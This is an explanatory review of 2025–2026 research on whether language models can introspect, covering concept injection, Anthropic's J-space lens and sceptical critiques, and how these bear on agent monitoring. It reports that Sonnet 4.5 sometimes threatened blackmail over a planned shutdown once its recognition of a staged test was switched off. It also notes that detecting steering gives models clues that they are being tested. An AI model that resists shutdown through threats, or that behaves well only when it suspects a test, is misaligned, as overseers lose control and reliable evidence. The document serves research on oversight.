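Detecting an injection didn't help a model resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa asked five models factual questions while adding a vector that pushed them towards a particular wrong answer. All five gave that answer more often after being trained to detect injections. For Gemma, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This was partly because the original models often produced nonsense under strong injections, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer clearly. The training also weakened safety. With no injection, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1% before training.

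An agent could therefore report that someone was manipulating its activations and still do what the manipulation pushed it to do. It would need a separate safeguard, such as a harness that stops the run when the agent reports an injection. The results also affect safety tests in which researchers alter a model's activations, as Hua, Qin and colleagues did to suppress a model's sense of being tested. A model that can detect the alteration has another clue that it is in a test.

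Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, tested whether training of this kind teaches a model anything more general about itself. They used Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Macar and colleagues had found the gates, but injected weaker vectors, and only while the model read the prompt. Before training, it claimed to detect a concept in 37.2% of injection trials and 75.4% of control trials, far worse than Macar and colleagues had found. Weaker injections and demands for very short answers may explain part of the difference, but the untrained model's ability clearly depends heavily on the test.

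After training, the model detected every injection of a new concept and raised no false alarms. A version also trained to name the concepts named them correctly 84.6% of the time. A version trained only to detect injections named just 2.6%, so learning to detect them did little to help the model name the concepts.

Thompson and colleagues then tried tasks that neither version had practised. They asked the models to think or not think about a word while copying a sentence, and neither kind of training significantly changed how well they controlled their activations. They also asked the models for facts about an injected concept without letting them name it. Asked whether "spears" were living or nonliving, every version answered "living". The version trained to name concepts gave "champions" as the opposite of "champions". These last tests used only six concepts each, but an ability that reached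 100% on the task it was trained for seems to have been of little use on the others.

### Thoughts a model can hold and report

An agent may need to keep an intermediate result or a warning in mind while it writes something else. Lindsey's fourth experiment tested this ability without injecting anything. Lindsey asked the models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while trying not to think about it, then measured how closely their activations matched the concept vector for that word.

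All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it, and most still represented it to some extent when told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums had about the same effect as a direct instruction. In Opus 4.1, the representation faded by the final layer, so the model could represent the word without it affecting the sentence.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) summarises a much larger study of this kind of internal content, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to use that word, immediately or later.

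The researchers calculated how a small change to the activations h in one layer would change the final layer's activations, h_final, at the same token and every later one. They averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h.

If W is the table of numbers that the model uses to turn its final activations into word scores, then, leaving out a scaling step,

word scores = W J h.

The words with the highest scores show what the model is ready to talk about. Anthropic calls this part of the model's activity the J-space, which holds a few dozen concepts at a time and makes up less than a tenth of the total. When the researchers removed it, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but it could hardly solve problems that needed several steps of reasoning.

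Changing this content changes what Claude reports. In one test, Claude silently chose a sport, and the lens showed "soccer". When the researchers replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby.

They also split concept vectors like Lindsey's into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in a vector. When they used the inside part to swap one concept for another, the new concept was among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they used the much larger outside part, adjusted to the same strength, this happened in 5% of trials. A model may therefore be able to report only a small part of its internal activity, and an agent that reports nothing unusual could have a fault in the part it can't report.

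The researchers also repeated the injection test, but they began Claude's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, so Claude only had to name the concept. When they injected "lightning" while Claude read the question, it reported a thought about lightning, and it named the right concept in most trials of this kind. That success rate is much higher than Opus 4.1's 20%, but the two tests seem to have measured different skills.

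Claude could also use the J-space on request. The researchers asked it to work out 3² − 2 without writing it down while it copied a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", though the written sentence contained no numbers. When told not to think about something, Claude thought about it less than when told to concentrate on it, but more than when nobody had mentioned it.

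This work has clearer uses for agents because much of the content arises naturally. When Claude read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out, the lens showed "ERROR". When it read search results containing a prompt injection, the lens showed "injection" and "fake". A harness could watch for such words and pause the agent before its next action, even if the agent had written nothing about an attack. But these are single examples, and Anthropic doesn't give detection or false alarm rates for them. The lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to write.

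Noticing something internally can change what a model does. Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never did so, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as it read the emails. When the researchers switched off patterns like these, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on recognising that the scenario was staged.

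To improve a model's conduct, Anthropic also trained it on how to respond if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its decisions, but not on the tasks themselves. Afterwards the model behaved dishonestly less often, even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space while it worked. Removing those patterns undid most of the improvement. By contrast, the detection training by Fonseca Rivera and Africa taught models to describe an internal change but did not help them resist it.

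## Does detecting an internal change amount to introspection?

When Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reports an injected thought about bread, it reports something that no reader of the conversation could know. Whether the report counts as introspection still depends on how the model arrived at it. The answer affects how far people should trust an agent's other statements about itself. If the agent examines its own state, a remark like "I was unsure about the permissions all along" deserves some weight. If a disturbance merely triggers a stock reply, the reply may still be a useful alarm, but it gives no reason to believe such a remark. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* adds that evidence of introspection may lead people to think that a system is conscious and to rely on what it says about its feelings.

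### Two sets of criteria

According to Lindsey, a model shows introspective awareness if its description of its internal state meets four criteria:

1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: the description depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. Internality: the state influences the description inside the model, and not through text the model has already written.
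4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers a fact about its own state before or while it reports it, instead of turning the state straight into words.

If a model calls itself a language model because it was trained to, its answer is accurate but not grounded. If it reports that it keeps mentioning bread, that report fails the third criterion, since anyone reading the text could draw the same conclusion.

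The fourth is the hardest to test. Suppose researchers stimulate activity that pushes a model towards the word "love" and then ask what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because that word has become the most likely. The answer is true, grounded and internal, but the model recognised nothing until it produced the word. Lindsey therefore asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. "Yes" is not the injected concept, so the model seems to need an extra step to give that answer. Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence and accepts that the experiments don't show metacognitive representations directly.

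*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. Privileged access means that the model's report depends on its internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. Second-order computation means that the report comes from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess".

They compare the second condition to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A language model uses its activations for everything it does. When it judges that a film review is positive, it relies on activations that represent the review's tone, but nobody would say it is introspecting on them.

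### A rule that passes most of the tests

Singh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a very simple rule. It measures the length of a list of activations, written ‖h‖, and prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length exceeds a threshold. (The length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares.) After an injection of strength α,

‖h + αv‖² = ‖h‖² + 2α(h·v) + α²‖v‖².

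If the injected vector v is unrelated to h, the middle term is close to zero and the length increases. For example, if ‖h‖ is 100 and the injection has a length of 75, the new length is √(10,000 + 5,625) = 125. A rule that flags any length above 115 would detect this injection and would not flag h without it.

The rule's reports are accurate, depend on the internal state, and don't depend on any text the model has written. They also meet the privileged access condition, because the prompt is the same with or without the injection. But the rule only compares two numbers, and nothing in it represents a thought as a thought, as the fourth criterion requires. Since the rule still answers Lindsey's yes-or-no question correctly, a model's success on that question doesn't show that the model meets this criterion.

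Singh and colleagues argue that calling something a representation should explain more than calling it a reliable trigger does. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends with the temperature, but saying that it represents the temperature adds little unless the system uses the strip as a stand-in for the temperature. They don't object to simple parts, so their argument still holds if human self-monitoring also depends on cells that respond when a signal is strong enough, as it presumably does.

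They suggest three kinds of stronger evidence. If the alarm is supposed to represent abnormality, it should respond to many kinds of it. Other processes should use the alarm, for example to make the model more cautious. The alarm should also track the interference itself. For the length rule, researchers could test this by making the activations longer without tampering, or by tampering without making them longer.

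The models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained to detect injections do badly on the first two, since their ability was narrow and didn't help them resist an injection. Macar and colleagues analysed a Gemma model that had no such training. Its detection looks less like a single threshold, because many features each respond to disturbances in particular directions, and the researchers ruled out the length of the injected vector as an explanation. Singh and colleagues cite this work as a first step towards the evidence they want, and acknowledge that they have no direct test for second-order computation.

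### Is the model just more likely to say "yes"?

An injection might make a model more inclined to answer "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in *Detecting the Disturbance*. They subtracted the model's score for "no" as its next word from its score for "yes". Without an injection, the difference was −3.96.

A strong injection in the first layer raised this difference by 3.19 when they asked the model whether it had detected a thought, and by 3.22 when they asked it questions such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost identical (correlation 0.999). The rise did not depend on the question, but any rise above the usual difference was counted as a detection, which is why the model appeared to detect thoughts with up to 97.3% accuracy.

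*Introspection or entropy?* reports a similar comparison on 14 open models. On average, injection moved answers to the detection question only 0.013 further towards "yes" than answers to factual questions. This difference varied widely between models; it was 4.14 in Qwen-1.7B and −2.83 in Qwen-32B. When the obvious answer to a factual question was "yes", such as whether the Earth is round, injection often pushed models towards "no". Injection may therefore make models less confident in whatever they would normally say, though a few models didn't fit this pattern.

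Lindsey's check with unrelated questions counted how often Claude models answered "yes", which can miss a shift in the scores. If d is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", and the model has to choose between the two, then

probability of "yes" = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

A shift of 3 raises the probability from 12% to 73% if d starts at −2. If d starts at −10, as it might for a question about whether the Earth is flat, the same shift raises the probability from 0.005% to 0.09%, an increase too small to notice by counting answers.

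#### Replies to the "yes" explanation

Macar and colleagues tried seven versions of the question on two open models. In one, they told the model that only 20% of trials contained an injection and asked it to be cautious. In another, they let a model that detected nothing talk about any concept, so it could mention the injected one without saying "yes". Under these two versions, both models still detected a moderate share of injections and raised no false alarms. Opus 4.1 had also done about as well as before when Lindsey gave it the option of talking about any concept, with a detection rate of 18%.

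Macar and colleagues next tested whether detection depends on a single direction in the activations that favours "yes". If it did, the difference between two concept vectors and the reverse of that difference couldn't both trigger a detection. Both did for 23.3% of the pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected. Switching off the 200 features that pushed hardest towards "yes" had no meaningful effect.

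These results count against a simple "yes" direction but not against a general loss of confidence, because two opposite disturbances could both make a model less sure of its usual "no". *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) provides better evidence about loss of confidence, repeating Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Injection in the middle layers often made "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no", even in trials where the model still answered "no". On ordinary questions whose answer is "no", injection made "yes" less likely, which is the opposite of what a loss of confidence would produce.

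They also asked questions that sounded more like the real one. After an injection, the Qwen model said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it said that another model had received an injection as often as it said that it had received one itself. At the layers where it distinguished between those two questions, it said "yes" to the real question more often than to any of the absurd ones. A tendency to agree with this sort of question therefore explains only part of the effect.

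Hahami and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the yes-or-no question. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the small Llama model which one. It chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they injected two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. They swapped the strengths and asked again to rule out a preference for the first or second sentence. A general shift towards "yes" can't explain either result, and Rubin and colleagues' experiment with nine numbered sentences supports the same conclusion. But the small Llama model succeeded only when the injection was in the early layers, whereas Claude did best with injections about two thirds of the way through its layers, so the two experiments may not be measuring the same ability.

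### Do models know what they have detected?

The models that Lederman and Mahowald tested could often detect that something had happened without identifying what it was. When the Qwen model reported a detection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" in 74.8% of 4,733 cases. "Apple" was also the Llama model's most common mistake, at 21.3%. Both models' wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partly identified the injected concept, their wrong answers should have been related to it in meaning instead.

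Lederman and Mahowald ran three further experiments to separate detecting an injection from naming the injected concept. In the first, they put the injected word into the conversation in advance, as though the model had written it. This raised the Qwen model's detection rate by at most 11.4 percentage points and its rate of correct naming by up to 17.7. In the second, they stopped the injection before the model began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but the model named the right concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle or later layers. In the third, they measured when the concept appeared in the answer. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words and right ones after 15 to 43, depending on the layer. The model seems to detect a disturbance early and guess at the cause, and the continuing injection sometimes pushes it towards the right word.

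*Introspection or entropy?* reports a simpler test that involved injecting one concept, such as "masquerades", and asking the model whether it detected a thought about another, such as "oceans". None of the 14 models said "yes" significantly more readily when the question named the injected concept.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found some evidence on the other side when they asked their Qwen model to pick the injected concept from a list of nine after the injection had stopped. The model's choices carried 0.61 bits of information about the concept, out of a maximum of about 3.17 (log₂ 9) for nine equally likely concepts. This rose to 1.05 bits, about a third of the maximum, after the model had read an explanation of how a model could introspect. General noise couldn't have produced this result. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection may leave a trace that makes the right word more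 likely without the model recognising it. A model that picks "programming" from a list may be doing the same thing as the model pushed towards "love".

#### People also misreport the causes of their behaviour

Noticing something without knowing what it is may still count as introspection. Under Lindsey's definition, a model need only recognise one property of a thought, such as that it was unusual. Lederman and Mahowald also call what they found introspection, and compare it to a 1977 account of the human mind by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson.

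Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often don't know why they do things and make up a plausible reason without realising it. In one of their studies, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position when asked why they chose it, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Singh and colleagues add that people's sense of how well they have memorised something can come from cues such as familiarity, without access to the memory itself.

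These findings count partly in the models' favour, since it would be unfair to demand more reliability from them than people have. But if people can sincerely give false accounts of their own minds, the fluency and confidence of a language model's account are no evidence that it is true. Even when Opus 4.1 named the right concept, Lindsey could verify only the detection and the name. The model may have invented its further remarks, such as that the thought felt "overly intense".

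### Unusual prompts and injected thoughts

Lindsey ran only two kinds of trial, with an injection and without. Something was unusual in exactly the trials where someone had changed the model's activations, so a model that could recognise only that something was unusual would have scored just as well. Singh and colleagues added a third kind, in which they changed no activations but put a strange instruction in the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

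The researchers first gave the models only Lindsey's two options. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B behaved much as Claude had, detecting a fair number of injections and raising few false alarms in ordinary trials. But both also often labelled the strange prompts as injected thoughts. That was perhaps the better of the two answers, so the researchers added a third option for tampering with the text. With three options, Llama performed close to chance and mostly reported an injected thought, while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also reproduced most of Lindsey's result with two options but failed with three. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported anything, so its results couldn't help settle the question.

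The strange instruction was in plain view just before the description of the experiment, so some of the failure may come from poor use of the text or a preference for one of the options, rather than from a lack of access to internal states. Singh and colleagues conclude that success with two options shows only sensitivity to the unusual. They don't conclude that the models can't introspect, and they think training could probably teach models to tell an injection from a strange instruction. They also accept that passing this test wouldn't prove introspection, because a simple detector could learn what an injection looks like.

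Nobody outside Anthropic can run this test on the Claude models, because it requires access to their activations. Lindsey did find that Claude could report an injected word while correctly copying an unrelated sentence, which suggests that it can keep a thought separate from text. But Lindsey asked for a word that the injection made more likely, so the experiment doesn't show whether Claude would mistake a strange prompt for tampering.

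### Predicting one's own behaviour

Other researchers have looked for introspection without introducing an internal change for the model to detect. In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained language models on facts about their own behaviour and asked them to predict how they would respond to new questions. Each model predicted its own responses better than a second model that had learned the same facts about it. *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a summary of the work, reports that the models had trouble predicting long outputs such as stories. The training also didn't make them better at related tasks such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

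This is evidence of privileged access, but a model could succeed by working out the answer it would give and then identifying the property it was asked about. A person asked whether they would choose tea or coffee can likewise imagine choosing without knowing anything about how they choose.

Singh and colleagues regard a study by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) as the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o to make choices, such as which flat to buy, on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person had random weights for five features of the options, and the training examples never stated these weights. When the researchers later asked how much each feature mattered, the model's reports correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. An untrained model's guesses correlated at 0.10, so common sense couldn't explain the result. But the model may have stored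 facts about these preferences during training and looked them up later, which would be self-knowledge without monitoring of a decision as it happens.

Training a model to predict its own accuracy can also teach it the simpler task of predicting how consistently it answers. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to estimate, before answering a factual question, whether they would get it right. On questions similar to the training examples, the models' confidence followed their true accuracy. In other subjects, it followed how consistently they gave the same answer, so a model that always made the same mistake would be confident in it.

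#### Labels that anyone could predict

Some apparent successes at introspection don't require access to internal states. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences about everyday conduct into two groups by the activations they produced in a model. They then showed the model some labeled sentences and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, and they took this as a sign that it could monitor its activations.

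Singh and colleagues found that the labels often matched something visible in the sentences, such as whether the conduct was wrong. When they used random labels to choose the pattern of activity that defined the groups, this match disappeared and the models did little better than always naming the larger group. In another version of the task, a simple program that used only the numbers representing each word before the model's first layer processes them did at least as well as the model.

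The same was true of a study in which models had to predict how strongly they would hold to a known fact, such as the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Choosing from three levels, Gemma 3 27B correctly predicted the strength of its original belief 48% of the time. A program given only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", was correct 57% of the time.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues use this kind of comparison to define introspection. A process counts only if it gives more reliable information about internal states than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments, models reasoned about their own temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects word choice. The models could appear to introspect under a looser definition but did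 not meet this one.

Whether a model meets this demanding definition depends on what the third party can see. An outsider who sees only the conversation couldn't detect an injected concept, so a model that detects one passes easily. But an engineer who can read the activations may do better than the model, as the simple program trained by Rubin and colleagues did.

### How strong is the case overall?

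Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of research on concept injection and repeated earlier experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. This weakens the case for introspection but doesn't settle the question. The models most likely to be capable of introspection belong to companies that don't let outsiders examine them. Shiller argues that researchers inside those companies should now have to show that their models really differ from the open ones.

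That conclusion depends partly on Shiller's assumption that, without good evidence, nobody should expect current training methods to produce introspection. Someone who already thought introspection likely might read the same results more favourably. The assumption seems reasonable, since models trained on human writing would talk about their thoughts whether or not they could observe them.

Some of the sceptical explanations are also compatible with one another, and some don't apply to every result. A shift towards answering "yes" explains the small Llama model's answers to yes-or-no questions, but not how the same model found the disturbed sentence. Sensitivity to the unusual can explain both, along with the wrong guesses of "apple". It is the simplest account of most of the evidence from open models. Lindsey could accept much of this account and still call the ability introspection, and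 so could Lederman and Mahowald. The strong claim, that a model forms a representation of its own thought and reports what that representation contains, has the least support.

### A use for a general alarm

An agent can benefit from noticing that something is unusual even if it doesn't introspect in the strong sense. The two open models that mistook strange prompts for injected thoughts were wrong about the source, but someone had tried to manipulate them. For an agent that reads web pages and emails, an alarm triggered by either strange prompts or altered activations could be more useful than one triggered only by altered activations. The harness could then check recent tool results for injected instructions and the activations for tampering.

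The agent's explanation should have little influence on that search. If an agent reports that someone has planted a thought about apples, the report of a disturbance may be worth investigating, but the detail about apples could mislead an engineer. An agent that acted on its own guess might discard a good tool result and keep the bad one.

A disturbance that makes a model less sure of its usual answers could also affect decisions unrelated to the alarm. For example, an agent might become more willing to agree that the user has approved a payment. A harness could check for this by asking the agent a few questions with known answers whenever it reports something unusual. If those answers have shifted too, it would be sensible to stop relying on the agent's judgement until someone has found the cause.
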